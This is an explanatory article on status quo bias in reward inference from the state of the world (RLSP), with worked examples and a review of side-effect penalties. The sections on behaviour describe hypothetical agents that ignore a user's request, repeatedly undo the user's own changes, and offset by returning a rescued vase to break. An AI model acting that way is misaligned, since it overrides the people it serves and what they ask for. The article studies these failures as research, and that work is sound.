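# Status quo bias in agents that maximise a reward inferred from the state of the world

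## Learning what people want from the state they leave behind

People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine that starts work there can learn a good deal about what they want by observing those surroundings. In AI research, status quo bias is a drawback of this method, in which a machine that infers people's preferences from the present state of the world tends to conclude that this state is about as good as possible. If it acts on that inference alone, it may do nothing, or resist changes that people would have welcomed. The name comes from Rohin Shah's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

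In the usual example, Alice asks her household robot to go to the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and Alice says nothing about it. A robot that does exactly what she said will walk straight through the vase, even if it can predict that the vase will break. But when the robot started up, the vase was intact, and Alice had been walking around the room for a long time. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argued that the robot can infer from this that it should go around the vase.

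### Agents, rewards and features

The robot is an agent in the sense of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect a high score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot is standing and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one square to the left or staying put. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up its score.

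The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives each state a number. A real house has too many states for anyone to write down a number for each, so designers usually choose a few measured properties of a state, called features, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. In Alice's room the features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and whether someone is at each of the doors. Her instruction becomes a stated reward with a positive weight on the purple door and zero weight on everything else. Her true reward, which the robot never observes, also has a negative weight on broken vases.

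Some made-up figures show how much the missing weight matters. Suppose each step spent at the purple door earns 1 point and the horizon is ten steps. The straight route, through the vase, reaches the door on the fourth step, and the detour reaches it on the sixth. Under the stated reward, the straight route earns 7 points and the detour 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose the robot also loses 2 points for every step that the vase is broken. If it breaks the vase on the second step, it loses 18 points over nine steps, so the straight route totals minus 11 while the detour still earns 5.

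Giving vases a weight of zero therefore means treating them as worthless, which is different from having no opinion about them. An agent that maximises the total will sacrifice any number of vases to finish two steps sooner. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already illustrated the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase of water in its way. One could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but a robot might damage many other things in the room, and they doubted that anyone could list them all.

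### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with behaviour, usually a record of a person doing a task, and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would roughly maximise. The inferred reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. Alice was heading for the black door and the robot needs a different one, so imitating her would take it to the wrong place. But if the robot had learned what she cares about on the way, it could use that knowledge on its own errand.

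Any behaviour is consistent with many different reward functions. For example, a reward of zero in every state is consistent with anything Alice might do, because it makes every possible behaviour equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour ill-posed for this reason. Researchers have to make further assumptions, and the most important one is about how people choose.

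People make mistakes, so we shouldn't assume that Alice always takes the best action. Researchers usually assume instead that she is noisily rational. When two actions differ little in value to her, she picks between them almost at random; when one is much better, she nearly always takes it. In the standard version, she chooses the better action about 52 times in 100 if the two differ in value by a tenth of a point, and more than 99 times in 100 if they differ by 5 points. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists and economists also use this model widely and call it Boltzmann rationality. It suits a person who knows what she wants and occasionally slips, but it suits less well someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, a case that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats separately.

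Under this model, some choices are stronger evidence of what a person wants than others. An observer learns almost nothing from seeing Alice step left when stepping right would have served her equally well. But if she repeatedly takes a longer route, the observer can conclude that something on the direct route matters to her, because a noisily rational person seldom does this for no reason.

### What an intact vase is evidence of

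Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs a record of what the person did, but the robot in Alice's room has only the observed state s_0, which is the state of the room when the robot first starts up. Shah and colleagues proposed treating s_0 as the last step of a trajectory whose earlier steps the robot did not see. Alice was acting in the room before the robot arrived, roughly pursuing her own reward, and her actions led to s_0.

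*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, considers three preferences Alice might have about a vase. If she had wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it by now. If she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. The vase is whole, so she most likely cares about keeping it whole. The argument relies mostly on the claim about indifference, which assumes that Alice had the opportunity to knock the vase over. If she had never gone near it, its survival would fit indifference just as well.

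Breakage is also permanent, so an intact vase is evidence about every earlier moment, since one careless step would have left shards in s_0. A carpet that Alice walked across this morning looks just like one that she avoided, so the final state is little evidence of her attitude to carpets. Dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust. Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude from such cases that a feature of the room is weak evidence of Alice's preferences if it would have come about under almost any preferences, and strong evidence if it would have come about only through some effort on her part.

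To apply that rule, the robot needs a model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the need to distinguish what the user could not control from what she deliberately designed. The robot cannot tell these apart from a snapshot alone, so it has to know that vases break and do not mend themselves, and that dust arrives without help. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the 2019 paper's algorithm, uses such knowledge to reconstruct what Alice must have done.

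The state of the world can show what people want done, as well as what they want left alone, as in the vase example. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, since someone must have put them there. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody took the trouble to arrange. They treat the state of the world as one kind of evidence, alongside demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical corrections and switching a robot off. They argue that each of these is a choice the person made, often without meaning to communicate anything.

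### Preferences that people forget to state

The state of the world reveals a different sort of preference than those other kinds of evidence do. Shah and Krasheninnikov ask the reader to imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for every dish it serves, with earlier dishes counting for more so that it works quickly. Such a waiter has reason to knock over the cabinet of wine bottles if that saves time, to track oil across clean furniture, to keep serving through a power cut, and to split one dish into several small ones to have more to serve. The designer didn't want any of this, but didn't think of it either. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that people have very many preferences of this kind and are used to having them satisfied.

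If that explanation is right, the robot can look for the missing preferences in the room itself. People forget to mention the wine bottles because the bottles are always upright, and the robot can see that they are upright. Instructions therefore tend to omit the preferences that the state reveals. The match is imperfect. Clean furniture is evidence that people don't want oil tracked over it, but a waiter can't infer from a tidy dining room that the portions shouldn't be cut into pieces. Shah's dissertation presents a theoretical result that the set-up as a whole is particularly well suited to inferring which aspects of the state should stay as they are.

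Amodei and colleagues had a similar idea three years before the RLSP paper. They expected side effects, the changes an agent causes that are not part of its task, to be harmful on average because they disturb "a status quo state that may reflect human preferences", and they took this as a reason to discourage side effects in general. Shah and colleagues went further by treating the state as data from which an agent might learn which side effects people mind and which they would welcome. They also used this idea to explain why "do nothing" seems such a safe default for a robot: once people have arranged a place as they like it, most changes make it worse.

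### The bias towards the observed state

Alice gives the robot instructions because she wants something to change. Suppose the robot discards her instruction and maximises only the reward it inferred from s_0. The inference assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward and ended up in s_0, and the reward functions that best explain this outcome mostly rate s_0 very highly. Since the robot is already in s_0, doing nothing (a no-op) will often be the best action if it is available.

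In the abstract of the dissertation, Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and explains that the inferred reward is likely to strongly prefer the observed state, since Alice is assumed to have already optimised that state for her preferences. The 2019 paper had already reported that the inferred reward would very probably give s_0 the maximum value and encourage no-ops, and that it would usually favour "the status quo" where a stated reward called for change. Both texts are right to use qualifiers like "likely" and "usually", because there are exceptions. In the apples example, the inferred reward favours more apples in the basket than s_0 contains, so a robot that maximises it will pick some.

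Status quo bias can lead a robot to misread a messy room. Lindner and colleagues imagine that Bob's room is untidy because he has been too busy to clean it. The mess is poor evidence of how tidy he would like the room to be, but a robot that treats the room as the product of his preferences will find little evidence that he wants it clean. If he then asks the robot to clean it, his request will conflict with the inferred reward.

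Shah's answer in the dissertation is that a robot meant to change anything will usually need to combine the inferred reward with other information about what people want. He models both using a robot that must maximise a reward function only the human knows. The robot forms an initial belief about that function from the state of the room, then corrects it through later interaction.

### The human bias of the same name

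Psychologists and economists had been using the phrase for decades in a different sense, to describe people's tendency to favour an existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of decision problems. Some versions presented all the options neutrally, and others described one of them as the existing arrangement. In a question with four car colours to choose from, 22% picked red when no colour was the status quo, 53% when red was, and 15% when another colour was. The groups were small (the neutral one had 23 people), but most of the questions showed the same pattern.

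Employees at Harvard behaved similarly with their health insurance. In every age group, those who had enrolled before 1980 were roughly two to four times as likely to hold the long-established Blue Cross plan as those who had just joined and were choosing afresh. Samuelson and Zeckhauser allow that some inertia is rational, since switching, or even deciding whether to switch, can take effort or money. Their questionnaire mostly removed such reasons, but the preference for the existing option remained. They attribute it to several causes, including a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains and a wish to avoid regret.

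A person with this bias chooses differently because of a label that has no bearing on what she wants, and she may well end up worse off by her own standards. For the students, the version of the questionnaire decided which colour was the status quo, and that carried no information about which colour they liked. The robot prefers s_0 because it infers that the room probably suits Alice, since she mostly acts in her own interest and her actions produced the room. If those premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable, and a robot that gave s_0 no special standing would be ignoring evidence. If a coin toss had arranged the room, the robot's preference would be as groundless as the students'. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could suggest little remedy for the human bias beyond urging people to weigh all the options evenly, whereas an engineer can change the robot's assumptions or give it more evidence.

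The contrast is less sharp when a person has little information. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that a student who knows almost nothing about a safety budget might keep the existing allocation, "reasoning that it must have been picked for good reason". The robot's inference about the vase is nearly the same. Human status quo bias can also affect the robot's evidence. A machine that estimated preferences from the health plans Harvard's employees held in 1986 would conclude that long-serving employees valued Blue Cross far more than new employees of the same age did, but some of that apparent preference would be inertia.

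## How a reward is inferred from one state, and why it favours that state

RLSP turns the argument about the vase into a calculation. Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce it through an algorithm that would be far too slow to run. That algorithm simulates what Alice would have done under every possible reward function and keeps the functions whose simulations end in a state compatible with s_0. RLSP uses probabilities instead, giving a reward function more credibility the more likely it makes s_0 as an outcome of Alice's behaviour. For this, the robot needs a list of features, a model of how the world responds to actions, Alice's starting state (or a range of guesses about it), and the number of steps she has been acting.

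### How Alice would act under a given reward

Shah and colleagues write the weighted sum of features as θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the features of a state s and θ lists their weights. Inferring the reward means estimating θ. If the features are the number of broken vases and whether Alice is at the black door, then θ = (−2, 1) subtracts 2 points for each broken vase and adds 1 point if she is at the door.

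For any θ, the robot has to predict how a noisily rational Alice would behave. The model uses two quantities. Q_t(s, a) is the value to Alice of taking action a in state s at step t, including everything she can expect to gain later. V_t(s) is the value of being in state s at that step. Her chance of choosing a is

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

and the two values come from a pair of formulas known as the soft Bellman equations:

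Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s) + the average of V_{t+1}(s′) over the states s′ that may follow

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

The robot solves these equations backwards, starting from the last step, after which Alice has nothing more to gain. In the ordinary Bellman equations of reinforcement learning, V is the Q of the best action. Here V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which acts as a "soft" maximum, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If one action is worth 5 and the other 0, V is 5.007, barely more than the value of the better action. If both are worth 0, V is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the formula adds a little value for having a choice.

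That credit exists because the model describes Alice as maximising her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions at random. The bonus allows poor choices to count as mistakes, so a single mistake by Alice never rules out a reward function. Including it doesn't require believing that people enjoy being random.

### Every past that could have led here

If the robot had watched Alice, it could multiply together the chances of everything she did and look for the θ that makes the product largest. That is inverse reinforcement learning under this model. But the robot has seen only s_0, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the things she might have done:

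p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over every past that ends in s_0

A past is a sequence of states and actions from Alice's starting state to s_0. Its probability is the product of her chances of choosing each action and the chances of each action leading to the next state. Statisticians call p(s_0 | θ), viewed as a function of θ, the likelihood.

The number of possible pasts grows very quickly with the number of steps. With five actions and twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions, too many to list. But in this model, what Alice does next depends only on where she is and what step it is. The robot can therefore begin with all the probability on the starting state, compute how it spreads over the states one step at a time, and read off the probability of s_0 after the last step. This method, called dynamic programming, only works directly if the world is small enough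 for a program to visit every state, as it was in the grid-like rooms that Shah and colleagues used.

This calculation uses the model of how the world works, which researchers call the dynamics, in two ways. The model determines what Alice could expect from each action when she chose it, and which pasts could have ended in s_0. If the robot did not know that broken vases stay broken, it would include pasts in which Alice smashed the vase and the vase later became whole. The robot would then learn much less about her from an intact vase.

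The robot considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of the features. A room with twenty features, each present or absent, can have over a million states, so a reward function with a separate number for each state would have over a million unknowns. A weighted sum has only twenty. A single state can't determine these weights exactly, but it can make some combinations of them much more plausible than others.

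### Five chances to break a vase

In a made-up example, a room contains one vase, which is whole at the start. At each of five steps, Alice picks one of two actions, one of which breaks the vase. Once broken, the vase stays broken, and her choice of action makes no difference. Each step that ends with the vase intact is worth θ to her. The robot arrives after the fifth step and finds the vase whole. Before seeing the vase, it considered three possibilities equally likely: Alice values the vase (θ = 1), she is indifferent to it (θ = 0), or she would like it broken (θ = −1).

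An indifferent Alice picks at random, so the vase survives with a chance of one half multiplied by itself five times. That is 1 in 32, or about 0.031. For the other two cases Gleave and Toyer supply a shortcut. In a world without chance events, the probability of any sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Of the 32 possible sequences, only one keeps the vase whole throughout, and it earns 5θ. Sixteen break the vase at the first step and earn nothing, eight break it at the second and earn θ, four earn 2θ, two earn 3θ and one earns 4θ. The chance that the vase is still whole is therefore

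p(intact | θ) = exp(5θ) / [exp(5θ) + exp(4θ) + 2exp(3θ) + 4exp(2θ) + 8exp(θ) + 16]

This comes to about 0.48 for θ = 1 and 0.0003 for θ = −1.

The chance is only 0.48, even for someone who values the vase, because she had to be careful five times in a row. The soft Bellman equations give her a 95% chance of sparing the vase at the first step, then 93%, 89%, 83% and 73%. She gets less careful because the model stops counting rewards when the robot arrives, so by the last step she stands to lose only one more step with the vase. A real Alice would presumably still value the vase after the robot arrives.

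To update its beliefs, the robot multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the chance of an intact vase if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that Alice values the vase rises from a third to about 94%. The probability that she is indifferent falls to 6%, and the probability that she wants it broken falls to 0.07%. The average weight, which was zero before the robot looked, is now 0.94. The intact vase favours Alice caring over being indifferent by about 15 to 1, and this is the comparison that matters in practice.

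Dust settles on the vase whatever Alice does, so a dusty vase has a probability of 1 under every possibility. The same calculation therefore multiplies each of the three equal beliefs by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

A chair that Alice can push to the left or right side of the room at every step is an intermediate case between the vase and the dust. If the robot finds the chair on the left, this reflects only her last choice, because she could have moved it at the last step wherever it stood before. The chance of finding it on the left in s_0 is 0.73 if each step with the chair there is worth 1 point to her, 0.5 if she is indifferent, and 0.27 if each such step is worth −1 point. Starting from equal priors, the robot ends up assigning these three possibilities probabilities of 49%, 33% and 18%, which gives an average weight of 0.31 in favour of the left.

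### Climbing towards a better fit

A robot can't check candidates one at a time when there are many features and each weight can be any number. RLSP instead starts with some θ and improves it in small steps. At each one it needs the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. Shah and colleagues show that

gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) = the weighted average, over all pasts that end in s_0, of the gradient of ln p(past | θ)

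where each past has a weight equal to its probability, given s_0 and the current θ. The gradient for a single past is the one that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched Alice act out that past. RLSP is in effect learning from demonstrations that it has reconstructed, and it relies most on the ones that it currently thinks most probable.

In a world without chance events, the gradient for a single past is the sum of the features along that past minus the total that Alice would be expected to collect from the same starting state if θ were her reward. Lindner and colleagues describe this as moving towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do if she had this reward. If θ predicts more broken vases than the reconstructed past contains, the weight on broken vases goes down.

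When the world involves chance, Shah and colleagues add a term that separates Alice's choices from her luck. If a gust of wind might have toppled the vase but didn't, the robot should not give her credit for that. Gleave and Toyer show that using the shortcut from the vase example in such a world wrongly makes people look like risk-seekers, as if they could choose their own luck.

In the vase room, every past that ends in s_0 has five intact steps. The gradient is therefore 5 minus the number of intact steps that θ predicts:

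| θ | Chance that the vase survives | Intact steps predicted | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 4.77 |
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 3.74 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 4.79 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 4.993 | 0.007 |

The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. It would be zero only if the prediction matched the reconstructed past exactly, which can't happen here because a noisily rational Alice always has some chance of breaking the vase. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with θ, so no finite weight fits best.

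A larger weight can mean either that Alice cares more or that she slips less often, and we can't tell which from her behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses a version of the model with a separate number for how noisy her choices are. Doubling both that number and all the rewards leaves her behaviour unchanged. RLSP fixes the noise at 1, so as θ grows, the Alice it describes comes closer to never slipping, which is compatible with observing one intact vase.

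### What the prior contributes

In RLSP, the weight stays finite only because of the prior, which describes how plausible each θ was before the robot saw the room. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, or bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero, it pulls the weight back towards zero with a strength equal to θ divided by the square of the curve's standard deviation, so the pull increases as the weight grows. The weight stops growing when this pull balances the gradient.

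In the vase room, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a final weight of 1.08, a standard deviation of 3 gives about 2.0, and one of 10 gives about 3.5. The robot sees the same intact vase in all three cases. It can infer that the weight is positive and probably not tiny, but beyond that the size of the weight depends mostly on the prior the designer assumed. This matters when the robot has to compare the inferred reward with a stated one.

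Shah and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that samples θ from the full distribution of beliefs instead of finding a single best value. It was slower and noisier in early tests, so they did not pursue it, and when they did use it, they averaged the samples. They note that the full distribution could be more useful than the average because it would show which weights are still uncertain, and the robot could ask Alice about those.

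### Why the observed state tends to score highest

RLSP's preference for s_0 comes from fitting θ to the evidence, not from an explicit instruction. To make s_0 more probable, the robot has to assume that Alice is more inclined to bring it about and less inclined to undo it. In this model her inclinations come from her rewards, so the fit raises the reward for whatever s_0 contains relative to the alternatives that were open to her.

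This is expected for the vase, where the evidence is good, but it also happens for the chair. The robot has no particular reason to think Alice cares where the chair is, yet its average weight has moved from zero to 0.31 in favour of the chair's current position. Every cushion, cup and magazine that she could have put somewhere else likewise gets a slight preference for its present position, so the room exactly as the robot found it scores higher than any rearrangement.

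These slight preferences add up. If there were ten such chairs, each of which Alice could move independently at every step, their present positions would together be worth 3.1 points per step, compared with 0.94 for the intact vase. A robot that maximised the average reward would rather break the vase than leave four chairs out of place. The robot is right to be less confident about each chair than about the vase, but it maximises the sum of the rewards, so many weakly supported preferences can outweigh a well-supported one.

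Jeon and colleagues suggest treating s_0 as an option that Alice implicitly chose from all possible states, which makes the preference for s_0 more explicit. The reward of each option is the average reward of the pasts that end in that state. If Alice hardly ever errs, the inferred reward function must give pasts that end in s_0 at least as high an average reward as pasts that end in any other state.

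They describe this as almost the same as RLSP, but in the vase room the difference is considerable. Under their version, an indifferent Alice is equally likely to choose either final state, so the vase survives half the time, compared with 1 time in 32 under RLSP. From equal priors, the belief that she is indifferent then stays at exactly a third, and the belief that she values the vase rises only to about two-thirds. RLSP's sum reflects that 31 of the 32 sequences of actions end with a broken vase. Without that count, the robot can't reason that someone who didn't care would probably have broken the vase by now.

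Lindner and colleagues also tested a cruder baseline that ignores the past. It sets the weights equal to the features of s_0, scaled to a standard length, on the grounds that s_0 is probably a good state. In one room, the feature is the number of broken vases, which is zero in s_0, so it gets no weight and the robot ignores the vase. In another room, Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The baseline rewards the remaining battery, which implies that batteries should not be used up. RLSP, which simulates her past, inferred that keeping the train running was worth a battery. By this comparison RLSP is the less conservative method, because it can infer that Alice gave something up to get s_0.

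### A reward for this state and nothing else

The preference for s_0 would be far more extreme if the robot did not have to express rewards as weighted sums of a few features. If every state could have its own reward, unrelated to the others, the easiest way to make s_0 likely would be to give it a high reward and every other state a low one. Lindner and colleagues warn that RLSP would then probably infer a degenerate reward of this kind, 1 for s_0 and 0 for everything else. If Alice can get to s_0 and stay there, multiplying this reward by a large enough constant makes it practically certain that she will, and no other reward function can fit better.

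Such a reward is useless as an account of what Alice wants, because it rates a room in which someone has moved a cushion no higher than a room that has burnt down. This is hard to see in the example with only a vase, which has just two states, so θ = 1 already gives 1 to s_0 and 0 to the other. Adding a chair makes the difference clear. With the average weights calculated above, s_0 scores 1.25, a room with an intact vase and a moved chair scores 0.94, and a room with a broken vase and the chair in place scores 0.31, so the robot can conclude that breaking the vase is worse than moving the chair. Under the degenerate reward, both changes lower the score from 1 to 0.

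Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem even with far more data, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues mention a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, and a reward that is positive for whichever action a perfectly rational person takes in each state and zero for the alternatives.

Noisy choices carry more information, but Cao and colleagues prove that they do not remove the ambiguity. Suppose an observer knows Alice's exact chance of taking each of k actions in each of n states. A reward that may depend on both state and action has n × k unknown numbers. Her behaviour fixes n × (k − 1) of them, so the observer can choose the other n freely. If the reward depends only on the state, as in RLSP, complete knowledge of her behaviour can determine it up to a constant under certain conditions, but a robot with a single snapshot knows far less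 than that.

RLSP avoids the constant reward, under which the vase has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving, because rewards that favour an intact vase make its survival much more likely. But the degenerate reward favours only what the robot observed, much like the reward that favours only the actions taken. The likelihood can't rule it out, because it fits the evidence as well as any reward can. Only restricting the reward to a small set of sensible features rules it out. This is why Lindner and colleagues, whose algorithm learns its features with a neural network, train that network on separate data about the environment and keep the reward linear in the learned features.

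### When another state scores higher

With a reward of the form θ·f(s), s_0 has the highest score only if no other state that the robot can reach has a larger θ·f(s). This condition holds for an intact vase, which can't be more than whole, but it may not hold for a feature that can still increase.

Suppose twenty books are lying on the floor, and at each of five steps Alice can either put one on the shelf or do nothing. Each book on the shelf is worth θ per step. The robot arrives after the fifth step and finds five books on the shelf, so Alice must have shelved one at every step. As with the vase, the likelihood keeps rising with θ, and from the same three equal priors the robot's belief that θ = 1 reaches 95%. But if θ is positive, six books on the shelf score higher than five, and twenty score highest. The robot has more time than Alice had, so it will carry on shelving if it maximises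 the inferred reward. The apple-picking room in the 2019 paper works the same way.

If Alice had shelved only three books in those five steps, s_0 would not be the best state she could have reached. The likelihood would then peak at a weight of about 0.15, so the robot would need no prior to keep the weight finite. It would infer that she mildly prefers books on the shelf and often didn't bother to shelve them. A robot acting on that weight would still aim to have all twenty shelved.

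No weight on the number of shelved books could make three the best number. A positive weight makes more books better, a negative weight makes fewer better, and a weight of zero makes all numbers equally good. The same holds for several features: if the features of s_0 lie strictly inside the range the robot could bring about, some other state gets a higher reward unless every weight is zero. To represent a person who wanted exactly three books on the shelf, the designer would have to add a feature such as the distance from three. Adding such a feature for everything in the room would bring back the degenerate reward. How strongly the robot favours s_0 therefore depends partly on which features the designer chose before the robot saw any evidence.

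Shah and colleagues nevertheless call it "very likely" that s_0 gets the maximal reward. Their assumption that Alice was pursuing her reward supports a weaker claim, that s_0 is a state she would probably end up in, given what she could do and how long she had. The stronger claim follows if she also had time to finish, so that the things she cares about are already as good as they can get. Many features of a household, such as unbroken vases and a clean floor, can't be improved further, but shelves and apple baskets are often unfinished. The remark is best read as an expectation about typical rooms.

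The same room can contain both kinds of feature. If the vase is beside the bookshelf, a robot that maximises the inferred reward will keep the vase whole and shelve the other fifteen books. It favours the present state of things already at their limit, and it continues changes that Alice has visibly begun. But it can miss changes that she wants and has never started. If she has been meaning for months to move the chair to the right-hand side of the room, the robot still finds it on the left and counts that as evidence that she likes it there.

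## What an agent does when it maximises only the inferred reward

Suppose Alice's robot ignored her instructions and maximised only the reward it inferred from s_0. In a still room where everything was already at its best, it would do nothing. If somebody changed the room, it would try to prevent or undo the change. If Alice had left a job half done, it would carry on with the job. In all three cases, the robot tries to keep θ·f(s) as large as it can. Researchers have tested some of these cases much more than others, and for one of them the best evidence comes from agents that don't infer a reward.

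### Doing nothing

In the room with one vase and one chair, the inferred reward is 1.25 points per step for s_0 and 0.94 for the same room with the chair moved. If Alice asks the robot to push the chair to the right, it can earn 12.5 points over ten steps by standing still, or 9.4 by doing what she asked at the first step. The inferred reward gives no points for following her request, so the robot stands still.

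Shah and colleagues thought this outcome likely, but not very interesting to test. They hoped eventually to use RLSP to correct badly specified instructions, so they built five test rooms, each with a stated reward, and had the robot maximise a combination of the stated and inferred rewards. The stated reward sets a task in every room except the apple-collection room, where it is zero everywhere. That is the only room in which the robot acts on the inferred reward alone, and it does not stand still there. The prediction that the robot would do nothing is convincing for a room like Alice's, but no experiment in the 2019 paper shows it.

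Standing still is also only one of several plans that can score equally well. If no feature records where the robot is, it can move around the furniture without losing points. And doing nothing keeps a room as it was only if nothing else changes it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Its example is a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent whose inferred reward favoured an undamaged car would steer, because its reward depends on the state of the world and not on how little it does. Likewise, if a cat is about to knock over Alice's vase, the robot will catch the vase, because it would lose 0.94 points for every remaining step if it stood still.

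### Preventing and undoing other people's changes

Alice would presumably be glad about the vase, but the robot would treat her own actions in the same way. If she pushes the chair to the right, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.94. The robot can restore the score by pushing the chair back to the left, and it will do so every time she moves it. A reward that depends only on the state is the same whether Alice moved the chair on purpose or the cat moved it by accident. The fact that Alice pushed the chair is good evidence that she wants it on the right, but this robot inferred its reward when it started up and has not revised it since.

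No other person acts in any of the 2019 paper's rooms after the robot starts, so Shah and colleagues could not observe this. The nearest evidence comes from agents with an explicit penalty for making the world differ from some reference state. Like the inferred reward, such a penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the world as it is. It is only an analogue, though, because a designer writes it by hand without evidence about what people want, and it applies to welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

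Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state has departed from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters compared with the task. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure. With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with s_0. With an inaction baseline, it compares the world with the state that would exist by now if it had done nothing since it started. The two are identical in a room where only the agent moves anything, but they come apart as soon as other people or natural processes are at work.

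For the measure, they propose relative reachability, which penalises an agent for putting states out of reach. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise a number that shrinks slightly with each step the journey takes. Then

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

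where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. The max means that the agent pays for states that have become harder to reach and gets no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

The room with the vase and the chair has four states, since the vase can be whole or broken and the chair can be on the left or the right. Suppose each change takes one step and each step lowers reachability by 1%. Breaking the vase makes both states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, for a penalty of about 0.50. Moving the chair puts no state out of reach but moves two states one step further away, for a penalty of about 0.005. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore about 100 times the penalty for moving the chair, whereas the loss in average inferred reward is only about three times as large, at 0.94 points for the vase and 0.31 for the chair.

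### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in small grid worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and nothing for touching the sushi. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

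With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, and the agent is penalised for this even though the customer caused it. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. These results are averages over 20 runs, each with the most favourable of eight values of β. Since removing the dish took no extra steps, even a small penalty could change the agent's choice. The test therefore shows which behaviour the penalty favours, but gives little evidence of how strong the penalty would be relative to the task reward if interfering slowed the task down.

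In the other test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline penalises the agent at every step after it rescues the vase, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

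| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the dish away from the customer | Agent rescues the vase and leaves it safe |
| Inaction since the start | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Inaction for the last step only | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent rescues the vase and leaves it safe |

The table gives the results for relative reachability when reachability falls slightly with each step. If reachability does not fall with distance, the agent with the inaction baseline also leaves the vase safe, because taking it off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty.

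Offsetting could happen in Alice's room too. Nothing else moves there, so the inaction baseline is s_0. A robot that received a one-time reward for moving the chair, and then a small penalty for every step the chair was out of place, would have a reason to push the chair back after collecting the reward.

The last row of the table describes the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing in only the latest step. The agent is then penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Some harm is delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, so Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo points to a remaining trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

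Under the stepwise baseline, the reference state changes as the world does. Once Alice has pushed the chair to the right, the penalty is measured against a state with the chair on the right. The reward in our example keeps s_0 as its reference, however much Alice changes afterwards.

*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* found a similar fault in an agent given an extra reward based on tasks it might have to do later. The agent interfered with other processes in a changing environment, but stopped when the designers gave it a baseline policy for comparison.

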